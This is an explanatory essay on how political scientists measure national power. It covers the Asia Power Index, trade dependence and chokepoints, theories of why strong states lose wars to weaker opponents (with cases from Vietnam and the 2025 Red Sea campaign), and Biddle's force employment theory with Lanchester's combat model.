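The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, ranks 27 countries and territories every year in its Asia Power Index. The institute's *What is Power?* defines power as a state's capacity to direct or influence the behaviour of others and the course of events. Four resource measures (economic capability, military capability, resilience and future resources) make up 55 percent of the index. The other 45 percent comes from four influence measures (economic relationships, defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence).

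In the 2026 Asia Power Index, published in November, the United States scored 78.9 out of 100, 5.3 points ahead of China, and India was third with 40.5, according to The Straits Times' *China closes military gap with US, upsetting Asia's power balance* (2026). The scores for individual measures are more informative. Global Times' *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (2026) reports that the United States and China scored almost the same for economic capability (86.7 and 86.1), but China scored far higher for economic relationships (91.8, against 58 for the United States). China therefore has a much stronger position in Asian trade and investment, although the two economies are about equally strong.

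The institute also publishes a Power Gap, which compares a country's influence with its resources. It fits a straight line that predicts a country's overall score from its resources, and the gap is the distance between the country's actual score and the line. These are some of the 2025 scores from Patton and Sato (2025), in *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report*, with the expected score worked out by subtracting the gap from the overall score:

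| | Overall score | Expected from resources | Power Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 38.8 | 27.5 | +11.3 |
| India | 40.0 | 44.0 | −4.0 |
| United States | 80.4 | 82.0 | −1.6 |
| North Korea | 12.8 | 21.0 | −8.2 |

Japan and India had almost the same overall score, but about 25 of Japan's 39 points came from the influence measures, compared with about 16 of India's 40. The pattern for India seems to have continued. *India closes gap with China in 2026 Asia Power Index* (Khan, 2026) reports that India is still below the line on power yield, which measures how well a country turns resources into regional influence. North Korea has a large army and nuclear weapons but few diplomatic or economic ties.

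The gap measures how a country compares with the rest of the region. The 27 countries' gaps add up to about zero, because a fitted line balances the countries above it against those below. The scores therefore can't show whether Asian countries as a group have become better at turning resources into influence. The United States and China have far more resources than the others, and such distant points pull the line towards themselves, so their small gaps are partly a product of the method.

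The influence measures may not capture influence itself. Patton and Sato describe them as what countries do with what they have, but most of the indicators count connections, such as embassies, alliances, trade shares, foreign students and direct flights. These connections are better described as another kind of resource. Japan's gap of 11.3 is good evidence that it has built many more ties than its economy and armed forces would lead us to expect, but not that other governments do what Tokyo asks.

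A few indicators come closer to measuring behaviour. One is how often a country votes with others at the United Nations, but this has the same chameleon problem as Dahl's senators, since a country can score well by following the majority without influencing anyone. Other indicators come from expert surveys. In 2025, shortly after Donald Trump announced large tariffs, the institute asked experts how effectively each leader advanced their country's economic interests abroad. China came first and the United States fifth, behind Singapore, Japan and Vietnam.

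That is at least a judgement about results, though it depends on what experts have noticed. The American score for diplomatic influence fell by six points in 2026, the steepest drop since the index began. Analysts in CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026) said that American setbacks were not necessarily bringing Asian countries closer to Beijing, and that some of these countries were strengthening defence ties with one another. The United States may well have lost influence, but we can't tell from its score which governments changed their behaviour.

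### Scoring one country's influence over another

The Asia Power Index gives each country a single score for the whole region. The Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity index, which Jonathan Moyer and his colleagues at the University of Denver developed with other institutions, gives a separate score for each pair of countries. It multiplies two quantities:

influence capacity of A over B = bandwidth × dependence

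Bandwidth is the volume of connections between countries A and B, including trade, trade agreements, arms transfers, alliances, embassies and shared membership of international organisations. Dependence is how much B relies on A for things such as trade, aid and weapons, relative to B's totals and the size of its economy. Bandwidth is the same in both directions, but dependence usually isn't, so A can have far more influence capacity over B than B has over A.

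The index multiplies bandwidth by dependence, so a country needs high values of both to score highly. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. A pair of rich countries with a bandwidth of 0.8 and a dependence of 0.1 gets 0.08, and so does a poorer pair with a bandwidth of 0.2 and a dependence of 0.4. The two relationships are probably quite different. The larger partner in the poorer pair could do a lot of damage by cutting ties while losing little itself, whereas the rich countries would both lose a great deal if they cut ties.

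As the word "formal" in its name suggests, the index leaves out bribes, personal friendships and propaganda. The word "capacity" is also accurate, because the index doesn't record what A asked for or what B did. It therefore shows the domain of A's influence, since it names B, but not the scope.

In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the American political scientist David Lake tried to measure authority, which is stronger than influence. He argued that some weaker states accept a stronger state's right to make certain decisions for them, in return for protection and order. Authority cannot be observed directly, so he measured signs of it, mainly in relationships with the United States.

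For security, he looked at the number of American troops per capita in the country and how many alliances it had that were independent of the United States. More troops and fewer independent alliances mean more hierarchy. For economics, he considered whether the country had tied its currency to the dollar, and its trade with the United States as a share of its economy, compared with its trade with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council.

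Some of these indicators record control that a state has already achieved. A government that lets a foreign army stay on its territory has usually given something up, and American troops arrived in West Germany and Japan because the United States had won a war. But the indicators record past influence, sometimes from decades ago, and a country may also adopt a policy for its own reasons. Ecuador adopted the dollar in 2000, during a banking crisis, because its own currency was collapsing. In 2009 it made American forces leave their air base at Manta. Ecuador therefore looked more subordinate on the currency indicator and less so on troops. Lake scored economic and security hierarchy separately, which is sensible because the United States could have authority in one and not the other.

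Lake also tested whether his scores predicted behaviour that was not part of them. He found that countries with higher scores spent less of their income on defence and were more likely to join wars alongside the United States. This is better evidence of influence than the scores alone, but the governments that invited in US troops may already have agreed with Washington, in which case some of them would have joined the wars anyway.

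### Dependence and chokepoints

The idea that trade gives one country power over another goes back at least to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which separates two effects of trade. The supply effect adds to a country's power resources through imports, such as oil and metals for its army. The influence effect gives a country the capacity to affect a specific trading partner that relies on the trade and fears losing it.

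Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. If the trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for most of its exports, but Germany would have lost little of its trade. He thought the effect was strongest where the weaker country gained most from the trade and would find it hardest to replace.

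Hirschman also proposed an index of how concentrated a country's trade is, calculated as the square root of the sum of its partners' squared shares. A country that sells 60 percent of its exports to one partner and 20 percent to each of two others scores 0.66, while one that sells equally to ten partners scores 0.32. Economists now use a close relative of this index to measure how concentrated a market is. Hirschman's index measures how exposed a country is, but it doesn't identify the partners the country is exposed to or whether they would be willing to cut the trade.

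A share of trade is evidence of power only when we also know what alternatives each side has. In 2020 China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China was buying more than a third of Australia's exports, so Australia would have seemed likely to give way if judged by trade share alone, but it didn't. Sellers of barley and coal found other customers, and China had left out iron ore, Australia's largest export, which Chinese steelmakers could not easily buy elsewhere. China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024.

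Responses to the 2025 US tariffs also depended on the target, although the United States had made the same kind of threat to each country. According to Patton and Sato, China responded with its own tariffs and tighter controls on exports of critical minerals, whereas other Asian countries sought a negotiated outcome. China ranked first in their index for its ability to withstand economic pressure, partly because it sells to so many markets.

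A country can also depend on different partners for different things. CNA reports that in the first ten months of 2026, Vietnam got more than 40 percent of its imports from China and sent nearly a third of its exports to the United States. China could stop Vietnamese factories by withholding parts, and the United States could leave them without customers, so each has leverage over Vietnam that the other lacks. Hirschman later thought he had overstated the value of such leverage. In a 1978 essay, he pointed out that the smaller country gives the relationship far more attention than the larger one does, and may work harder to escape it.

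Trade shares also miss countries that matter because of where they are in a network. Suppose ten countries all trade with each other, making 45 pairs, and every payment passes through banks in one of them. That country belongs to only nine pairs, or 20 percent, but it could interrupt trade in all 45. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that many global networks have hubs like this, and that governments can use them to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). American export controls on AI chips rely on the chokepoint effect.

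One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The European Union opposed this and tried to protect European firms that traded with Iran, but SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks. American pressure almost certainly caused the suspensions, since European governments wanted the opposite, so this is achieved control and not just a capacity. But Iran's government did not accept Washington's demands. It began to breach the agreement's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the agreement allowed 3.67 percent. The chokepoint gave the United States much more power over a payments company than over the government it was trying to change.

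Farrell and Newman add that a government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. A hub on a country's territory is therefore only a power resource until we know that the government has both. If it does, and a named target has no other route, the hub is a reasonable measure of relational power.

### Why Beckley rejects outcomes

The measures discussed so far capture ties or dependence, which are easier to observe than influence. Michael Beckley, who proposed the proxy for net resources, argues that measuring power by outcomes is a bad idea in any case, for three reasons.

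One problem with measuring influence directly is that each outcome concerns a single issue. In July 2012 the foreign ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, failed to agree on a joint statement for the first time in its 45 years. Cambodia, which chaired the meeting and received a lot of Chinese aid, refused to mention disputes in the South China Sea. If China influenced that decision, as most observers thought, we can learn something from it about China's influence over Cambodia's diplomatic statements, but very little about whether China could get Japan to give up an island.

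Beckley is right about this, but an analyst can study a class of similar cases, such as China's requests to governments that rely on its aid.

He also argues that we know an outcome only afterward, which is too late for a government that has to plan. His last reason is that judging power by outcomes would rank North Vietnam as more powerful than the United States.

Dahl's measure uses probabilities, which an analyst can estimate before the event, in time for planning. Each estimate covers only one relationship. If the United States had only a 20 percent chance of making Hanoi accept a divided country, that would not show how much power it had over Canada or Japan.

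Analysts can also check such probabilities, though not from one case. If an analyst gives each of 20 unrelated threats a 70 percent chance of success, and those estimates are right, about 14 threats should work. The chance that nine or fewer work would be only about 2 percent, so a result that low would be good evidence that the estimates were too high. This checks only half of Dahl's formula. To check the other half, the baseline, the analyst would also have to forecast what similar governments do when nobody threatens them.

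Beckley is partly right. The estimates behind a relational measure usually come from past outcomes, expert opinion and the resources on each side, so the measure still needs the resource data he prefers.

### When the target gives in first

Like lists of disputes, outcome measures miss quiet concessions, a further problem that Beckley's objections don't cover. Researchers can detect some of these concessions if they look early enough. In a 2003 study of American economic pressure, Drezner found that targets often gave in at the threat stage, so a list of sanctions that the United States imposed would leave out many of its successes. When a state concedes without being threatened, there may be no event to record.

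Finland during the Cold War is the classic case of influence that a troop count misses. It was a democracy with no Soviet troops after 1956, but its politicians and editors avoided offending the Soviet Union. In 1974 a Helsinki publisher dropped the Finnish translation of *The Gulag Archipelago*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn's account of the Soviet labour camps, and it came out in Sweden instead. Lake's count of foreign troops would have given the Soviet Union a score of zero in Finland in that period.

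Dahl's formula can also give zero here, as it can for officials whom a stronger state has already won over. If the publisher has a 0.9 probability of dropping the book whether or not Moscow complains, the difference is zero. The mistake is in the baseline, a Soviet Union that stays silent but is just as strong. If the baseline is instead a Finland with no powerful neighbour, where the probability of dropping the book is 0.05, the difference is 0.85.

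An analyst can estimate that other baseline by comparing the target with similar countries that don't face the same neighbour, as Sweden's publisher suggests here, or by looking at what the target does when the stronger state becomes weaker. Finland applied to join the European Community in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved. That fits the idea that fear of Moscow had been holding it back, although Finland was also in a deep recession and Sweden, its neighbour and competitor, had already applied.

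Some influence works through rules that aren't aimed at any particular actor. Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, call this institutional power, in which actors control others indirectly through institutions that determine, for example, who takes part in debates and makes decisions. They distinguish it from compulsory power, the direct control of one actor by another that Dahl described. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 percent of the votes for its most important decisions, and the United States has about 16 percent, so it can block them alone. Other members have little reason to propose a change they expect the United States to block. An index that counts shared memberships misses this difference in influence because it records the same kind of tie to the Fund for every member.

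Once analysts accept that influence can be unseen, however, they can find it anywhere. Finland's caution could be evidence of Soviet power, or of a small country's sensible preference for quiet relations with a large one. To attribute that caution to Soviet power, an analyst should have evidence that the Finns wanted something else and gave it up because of the reaction they expected from Moscow. Cabinet minutes, private letters and publishers' files sometimes provide evidence of both, but usually only decades later.

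## Why do strong states lose wars against weaker opponents?

Finland's publishers gave way to a stronger neighbour without a fight. Other weak states and movements have fought much stronger opponents, and got what they wanted in about a quarter of recorded contests. Scholars have blamed unequal stakes, mismatched strategies, the kind of aim the strong side pursues, and armies built for a different kind of war. Each explanation bears on Baldwin's question of whether strong states that lose use their resources badly or have the wrong ones.

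### Unequal stakes

Before 1914, industrial powers usually crushed resistance in their colonies with small forces. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain why the same powers, with far larger armies, lost to the same peoples after 1945. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with 15,000 locally based troops, but lost the war there in 1954 with nearly 200,000.

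Mack argues that when only one side can invade the other, the war is total for the weaker side and limited for the stronger one. French troops occupied Vietnam and Algeria, but the guerrillas there could not threaten France's survival. In a total war, fighting takes priority over everything else a government wants, while in a limited war it competes with goals such as welfare programmes and low taxes. As casualties and spending rise, more people in the stronger country question the war. The guerrillas can't destroy the stronger country's army, but they can win by remaining undefeated and keeping casualties and spending rising until its government lacks the political support to continue.

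In 1957 the French army destroyed the nationalist underground in the city of Algiers, partly by using torture. The nationalists never regained the military initiative, and France eventually had 400,000 men in Algeria, but it still gave up the country in 1962. Mack thinks French voters turned against the war mainly because of the harm it did to France, and only partly because of the harm it did to Algerians.

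Mack thought the loss of will followed from the relationship between the two sides, which an analyst can see before the war starts. He did not think timid leaders or poor generals were the cause, so his explanation gives little support to people who blame rich states for converting their resources badly. He wrote that political constraints on a great power's resources "are as real as if those resources did not exist". At its peak, the American force in Vietnam was about a quarter of one percent of the American population. If no president could have sent ten times as many people to a war like that, an analyst who counted them as available made the mistake that Baldwin describes.

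Mack's evidence is a set of case histories, mostly of wars that the weaker side won, and he thought there were too few for statistical tests. He also made exceptions for white settlers, who fight on because they would lose their homes, and for the Soviet Union, which had strong security reasons to crush Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. These exceptions are sensible, but they make the theory harder to test, because Mack gives no way of telling in advance how strong an interest must be to justify an exception.

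A state's power is also a poor guide to how much it thinks it has at stake, because a great power can persuade itself that a small place matters a great deal. Ivan Arreguín-Toft points out in *How the Weak Win Wars* that Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in 1899 because it believed that losing the Cape would endanger India and therefore the empire.

### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft looked instead at how the two sides fought. He collected about 170 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. To measure strength, he multiplied each side's population by its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's result to allow for its other commitments, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. Because the two figures are multiplied, a state with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent would qualify.

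He divided strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which aim to break its will. Indirect strategies include guerrilla warfare and what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as killing civilians. The strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63 percent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the approaches matched and 4.9 years when they didn't. He argues that a mismatch lets the weak side avoid the strong side's advantage, and the delay then gives the political pressures Mack described time to take effect.

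The difference is large, but it rests on few cases. The shares that Arreguín-Toft gives for each half-century imply that only about 22 of the wars were mismatched. The weak side won about 14 of those and about 35 of the 148 matched wars, so roughly seven in ten of its victories came in wars that the theory predicts it will lose.

The theory also explains little of the change over time. The weak side won about one in eight of these wars between 1800 and 1849 but more than half after 1950. Over the same period, mismatched wars rose from 6 to 22 percent of the total. If the weak side's win rates in matched and mismatched wars had stayed constant, that rise would have raised its overall share of victories only from about 26 to 33 percent. Something else must also have contributed, such as the spread of nationalism or foreign support for rebels.

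Some of the coding also depends on how the war went. Arreguín-Toft counts a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own damage assessments cast serious doubt on the campaign. A bombing campaign that worked quickly would not count. He also codes stalemates as defeats for the strong side, which raises the weak side's win rate.

Choosing the wrong strategy seems like a lack of skill, because armies can change strategy, as Britain did in South Africa. After the Boers turned to guerrilla warfare, the British put civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, and won the war. But Arreguín-Toft also argues that forces, equipment and training are "not fungible", so an army prepared for tank battles in Europe can't quickly become good at fighting guerrillas. His theory supports both sides of Baldwin's argument,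 because an army that uses the wrong strategy may lack either the skill to choose a better one or the right resources to carry it out.

### What the war is for

A state can capture a capital or destroy a missile site without the enemy's agreement, but it can't make an enemy give up a claim, or a population accept a government, unless those people choose to comply. Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, argues that this difference explains many defeats of strong states. The more an aim depends on the target's choice, the more the result depends on resolve, and the more likely a strong state is to underestimate what it will take to win.

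Suppose a state will spend up to $15 billion on either of two wars, and expects each to cost $10 billion. The first is to seize an island. The state can count the defenders, so it knows the cost will be between $8 billion and $12 billion. The second is to make a neighbour abandon an ally. The cost depends on how much punishment the neighbour will accept, so it could be anything from zero to $20 billion. If every amount in that range is equally likely, the state will give up the second war a quarter of the time, but will never give up the first.

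According to the summary of Sullivan's research in Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, major powers' interventions lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75 percent of the time when "brute force" could achieve the aim. When the aim depended on the target's compliance, they lasted 36 months and succeeded less than half the time. The University of Georgia's *Power play* reports that the most powerful states have failed in 39 percent of their military operations since the Second World War.

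Sullivan's explanation is the closest of the four to Baldwin's. The same troops can be suited to taking a city but not to winning its people's consent. Will still matters, but mainly the target's will, which can't be measured by looking at the strong state's resources.

### The trouble with measuring resolve

Like skill, resolve explains nothing if analysts infer it from the result. People often do this when they say that North Vietnam was more determined than the United States because it kept fighting and won. Mack partly avoids this problem by inferring stakes from who could invade whom. But he also says that what ultimately matters is what opponents of the war believe is at stake, and analysts may learn that only after the protests have started.

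Sullivan avoids the problem by classifying the state's aim, which it has before anyone knows the result. *Under the Influence*, in World Politics Review, describes how she and Michael Koch judged 126 interventions since 1945 against the intervening states' original political aims. The analyst doesn't need to know how determined the target was. Sullivan predicts that strong states will do worse, on average, when they need the target's compliance, and the data could have contradicted this.

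Judging a war by the government's original aim also prevents the government from declaring success by lowering its goals during the war. But someone still has to decide how to describe that aim. "Keep the south of the country out of the enemy's hands" sounds achievable by force, while "make the enemy stop trying to take it" requires the enemy's consent, and a government may mean both. The method predicts results for a class of wars, so a president can't use it to predict how stubborn a particular opponent will be.

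### Armies that can't find the enemy

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so much less often in the twentieth, and Lyall and Wilson attribute the change mainly to armies' use of vehicles. A nineteenth-century army lived off the land and marched through villages, so its soldiers had to deal with the villagers. A mechanized army brings its own supplies and has less contact with villagers, so its soldiers learn less about who the insurgents are. They are therefore more likely to punish the wrong people and create new enemies.

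Lyall and Wilson measured mechanization by the number of soldiers per vehicle, and found that more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. States were also more likely to lose when they were occupying foreign territory or when their opponents had outside support. Rough terrain made no difference, although many people assume it helps guerrillas.

They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which had fewer vehicles and patrolled more on foot, did better around Mosul than the heavily mechanized 4th Infantry Division did around Tikrit. The comparison holds the country, the year and the national government constant, but not the local politics. Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, and many people there lost jobs and status when he fell.

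The results for all 286 wars have a similar weakness. Armies acquired vehicles in the same decades that colonial rule lost its legitimacy and rebels gained access to radios and automatic rifles, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

If Lyall and Wilson are right, mechanized armies are a clear example of having the wrong resources, because the vehicles that help them win conventional battles make them worse at fighting insurgents. Skill may still matter, since commanders can order soldiers out of their vehicles.

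### Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft divides the American war into four overlapping contests:

| | American approach | Opponents' approach | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the North | Indirect | Direct | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas | Direct | Indirect | Guerrillas |
| Forced resettlement and killing of guerrilla leaders | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

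His theory fits all four rows, but the Americans did better in two and worse in two, so the table alone can't explain who won the war. He classifies the whole war as mismatched because he judges that the fight against the guerrillas decided it. Yet he also says that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, and the war went on for four more years. The offensive that took Saigon in 1975 was conventional, with tanks, and came after the Americans had left.

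Lyall and Wilson's argument explains some of the US failure in South Vietnam's villages. The US Army relied on artillery and air strikes, which killed civilians and turned villagers against the South Vietnamese government. Small units of US Marines who lived in villages and patrolled with local volunteers got better results, though slowly. But better information about guerrillas would not have stopped North Vietnam's regular army.

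Mack's theory explains why the Americans left Vietnam. In the Tet offensive of early 1968, the communists attacked cities across the South and suffered terrible losses, but the attacks shocked the American public. Lyndon Johnson refused the army another 200,000 men and did not run for re-election. Weak will is not a full explanation, however, because the United States fought for eight years. Arreguín-Toft argues that it limited the war because it feared Chinese intervention, not because it thought South Vietnam was unimportant.

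Sullivan's theory best explains why winning battles did not end the Vietnam War. In February 1966 Robert McNamara said that the United States did not aim to overthrow the government in Hanoi, only to stop the insurgency and aggression it directed in the South. The Americans therefore needed Hanoi to decide to stop. By 1967 McNamara had concluded that finding North Vietnam's breaking point would have meant virtual genocide. The United States could destroy North Vietnam but had no acceptable way of making it give up, and the Americans lost patience first. Baldwin's explanation fits this better than the claim that Washington had the right resources and used them timidly.

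### The Red Sea in 2025

The American air campaign against the Houthis in 2025 is a useful recent test because it had a clear beginning and end. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, citing the war in Gaza. They paused during a ceasefire there in January 2025, then announced in March that they would resume attacks on Israeli ships. The United States began bombing them on 15 March. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the campaign would end when the Houthis agreed to stop shooting at American ships.

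American forces hit more than a thousand Houthi targets in seven weeks. On 6 May President Trump announced a truce, mediated by Oman, under which the Houthis would stop attacking American ships. The Houthis kept firing missiles at Israel, and in July they sank two Greek-operated merchant ships.

Sullivan's theory fits well, because air strikes could destroy launchers but the stated aim required the Houthis' agreement. They agreed, so the campaign succeeded by Hegseth's standard. But the Houthis had not hit a merchant ship since 2024, and in March they had threatened only Israeli ones. Much of their fire at American warships, which the truce ended, was a response to the bombing. In Dahl's terms, they were already fairly likely to leave American ships alone without the campaign, so it probably achieved less than the truce suggests.

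Mack's theory fits too, although hardly anyone in the United States protested. In *Why Trump Suddenly Declared Victory Over the Houthi Militia* (2025), the New York Times reported that the first month cost about $1 billion and that the general in charge had proposed a campaign of eight to ten months, but Trump wanted results in 30 days. Officials also worried about using up precision weapons that they might need against China. The war competed with other goals, as Mack expects of a limited war, though in this case the competition was inside the government.

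Arreguín-Toft would probably call this a mismatch, because the Americans attacked Houthi forces directly while the Houthis hid their launchers and waited. Lyall and Wilson's measure doesn't apply because there was no American ground army, but pilots have even less contact with local people than soldiers in vehicles do.

Saudi Arabia and its allies had already tried something like the longer campaign, which weakens the argument that it would have worked with enough will. They began bombing the Houthis in 2015 and supported troops on the ground, with much more at stake because Yemen is next door. When a truce began in 2022, the Houthis still held the capital.

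## How does the use of forces change what troops and weapons achieve?

The Houthis outlasted American bombing partly by hiding their launchers. The American defence analyst Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that hiding matters just as much when two regular armies fight. He argues that since about 1900 weapons have been able to destroy almost anything their users can see and reach, so battles depend largely on how well each side keeps its troops from being seen and hit. He calls the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons "force employment", and he thinks that counting troops and weapons can badly mislead anyone who ignores it.

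Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US Congress heard many forecasts of American casualties. Owens (2006) notes in *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, that even the closest was wrong by a factor of two and most were more than ten times too high. Iraq had thousands of tanks and an army with eight years' experience fighting Iran, but its defence collapsed after a hundred hours of ground fighting.

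### Three yardsticks

Biddle's theory covers only conventional land wars in which large forces fight for territory, not guerrilla, naval or nuclear war. He measures military power by the losses an army inflicts and suffers, the ground it gains or holds, and how long this takes. An attacker is more capable if it can destroy a larger defending force over a larger area, in less time and with fewer casualties of its own. A defender is more capable if it can keep its troops and its ground while slowing the attacker and inflicting heavier casualties.

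An army can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose one attacker advances 50 km in a week and suffers 20,000 casualties, while another advances 10 km in a month and suffers 2,000. A government that expects its enemy's allies to arrive soon would probably prefer the first result, and one that is short of soldiers would prefer the second. Biddle therefore doesn't combine territory, time and casualties into one score.

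Analysts often measure losses by the loss-exchange ratio, an army's own casualties divided by those it inflicts. The Correlates of War Project counts both the United States in 1991 and the Soviet Union in its 1939–40 war against Finland as winners. The American ratio was below 0.03 and the Soviet ratio above 5, so the Soviet army suffered more than 150 times as many casualties for each one it inflicted as the American army did.

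Loss ratios can mislead too. German leaders wrongly took the war in Finland as evidence that they could conquer the Soviet Union. Loss counts are also often disputed. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on historical battles, points out that the German and Soviet armies at Kursk in 1943 counted "destroyed" tanks differently and had different approaches to recovering and repairing damaged ones.

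### The modern system

By 1918, after years of heavy losses, the armies on the Western Front had learned how to move under fire, using methods that Biddle calls the modern system.

For example, an infantry company might have to cross a kilometre of farmland towards a defended village. It uses cover, such as ditches and walls, to stop bullets, and concealment, such as smoke and woods, to avoid being seen. The soldiers spread out (dispersion) so that one shell can't hit many of them. Some fire at the defenders to make them keep their heads down (suppression), which works even if they hit nobody. Meanwhile, other small groups rush forward, each choosing its route according to the ground in front of it.

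The company also needs help from tanks and artillery, because each arm has weaknesses that the others can make up for. Soldiers call this combined arms. For example, infantry can find anti-tank crews hidden in a hedge, and tanks can destroy a machine-gun post that is holding up the infantry.

These methods make an attack slower and much harder to command. A general can watch a thousand men walking in a line, but not a hundred small groups crawling along ditches, so sergeants and lieutenants have to make decisions that senior officers once made, which many armies can't or won't allow.

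The modern system also covers how generals arrange whole armies, including what Biddle calls differential concentration. Suppose two armies each have ten divisions along a 100 km front. The attacker puts six of its divisions against one 10 km sector and spreads the other four along the rest. If the defender spreads its ten divisions evenly, it has only one in that sector and is outnumbered six to one there.

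A defender can respond by holding four divisions in reserve. That leaves only 0.6 of a division in the threatened sector at first, but if all the reserves arrive in time there will be 4.6, and the attacker's advantage there will fall to about 1.3 to one. The defender gains that time by arranging its positions in depth, one behind another over many kilometres, so that the attacker has to fight through several. The reserves can counterattack when the attackers are tired and far from their own artillery. Defending this way means giving up some ground at first, which governments dislike, especially if their citizens live on it.

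If the attackers get through all the defensive positions before the reserves arrive, they can move into the area behind those positions and destroy headquarters and supplies. Such a breakthrough is rare, but it can gain a lot of ground quickly with few losses. It is safer to take a limited piece of ground, then stop and prepare to defend it, but this gains less.

### What exposure does to numbers

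A simple model shows why exposure matters so much. It isn't Biddle's own model, which is more complicated. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War. Let A be the number of attackers and D the number of defenders. Each attacker puts α defenders out of action per minute, and each defender puts β attackers out of action:

dA/dt = −βD  and  dD/dt = −αA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αA² − βD² stays the same throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when:

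αA² = βD²

Numbers count as a square because extra soldiers both fire more shots and give the enemy more targets to work through. 3,000 attackers therefore match 1,000 defenders who are nine times as effective, since 1 × 3,000² = 9 × 1,000². One way for defenders to be more effective is for the attackers to be easier to hit. The table shows what happens if the soldiers and weapons are otherwise equal and both sides fight to the end:

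| How many times easier the attackers are to hit | Who wins | Winner's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attackers | 172 of 3,000 |
| 2 | Attackers | 354 of 3,000 |
| 9 | Neither | Both sides wiped out |
| 10 | Defenders | 684 of 1,000 |

Attackers who outnumber defenders three to one lose that advantage if they are ten times as exposed. If they use cover and suppression to become only twice as exposed, they win with losses of about an eighth of their force.

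If a new weapon made troops in the open twice as easy to hit but careful troops only a tenth easier, exposed attackers would need about 4,500 soldiers to match the defenders, up from about 3,200. Careful attackers would still win with 3,000, though their losses would rise from 354 to 392. Biddle's main claim about technology is that better weapons should widen the gap between armies that can use the modern system and armies that can't, but matter much less between two armies that both use it.

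Lanchester's model assumes that every soldier can fire at every enemy and nobody retreats. Real battles are rarely like that, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But even in the model, an analyst who knows only the two headcounts can't tell which row of the table applies.

### Three battles

Biddle chose two of his historical cases because theories based on numbers or technology should have explained them easily. If his own theory explained them better, that would be stronger evidence for it.

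In March 1918, the Germans attacked the British near the Somme in Operation Michael. They had few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, and until then defenders on the Western Front had usually stopped attacks within a few kilometres. But the Germans used modern-system tactics against a shallow British defence with few reserves, and they advanced about 60 km in two weeks. In 1916, the British and French had taken four and a half months to advance about 10 km in the same region.

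Biddle considers other explanations, such as the thick fog on the first morning, and finds them insufficient. By his own measures, though, Michael was a mixed success. The Germans did far better than earlier attackers in ground gained and time taken, but each side lost roughly a quarter of a million men, and the Germans couldn't turn the breakthrough into a decisive victory.

Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy in July 1944, should have succeeded if tanks, aircraft and numbers decide battles. Heavy bombers attacked first, and the British had three armoured divisions on a narrow front. They still lost several hundred tanks and gained only about 10 km. The German defence was well concealed and more than 10 km deep, with strong reserves, and British tanks crossed open fields without enough infantry to deal with the hidden guns.

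It is harder to say whether Goodwood failed. Some historians argue that General Montgomery mainly wanted to draw German tanks away from the Americans further west, who did break out a week later. Biddle doesn't think this explains the result. The tank losses support his theory whatever Montgomery intended, because no plan required losing so many.

In both battles, the side that looked weaker on material measures did better, so the two cases support each other well. But there are only two, and Biddle already knew the outcomes when he judged each army's tactics.

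Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, rejected both of the usual explanations for the coalition's one-sided victory in the Gulf War, its advanced technology and Iraqi weaknesses such as poor morale. His later *Military Power* tests each explanation against what happened. If bombing had destroyed the Iraqi army, few vehicles would have been left to fight, but many survived and some units fought back. If the newest tanks had made the difference, the US Marines, who had older ones, should have suffered more losses, but they also lost very little. Numbers cannot explain the result either, because some American units won without outnumbering the Iraqis they met.

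His own explanation is that advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. The Iraqis hid their positions badly and had little warning of attacks, so American crews could use their sights and guns to full effect. If the Iraqis had been well hidden, crews with the same weapons would have found fewer targets.

### Testing the theory with data

Battles chosen for study can't show how well a theory works in general, so Biddle also ran statistical tests on wars, battles and weapons. Because no data set recorded how armies used their forces, he had to test the theory indirectly.

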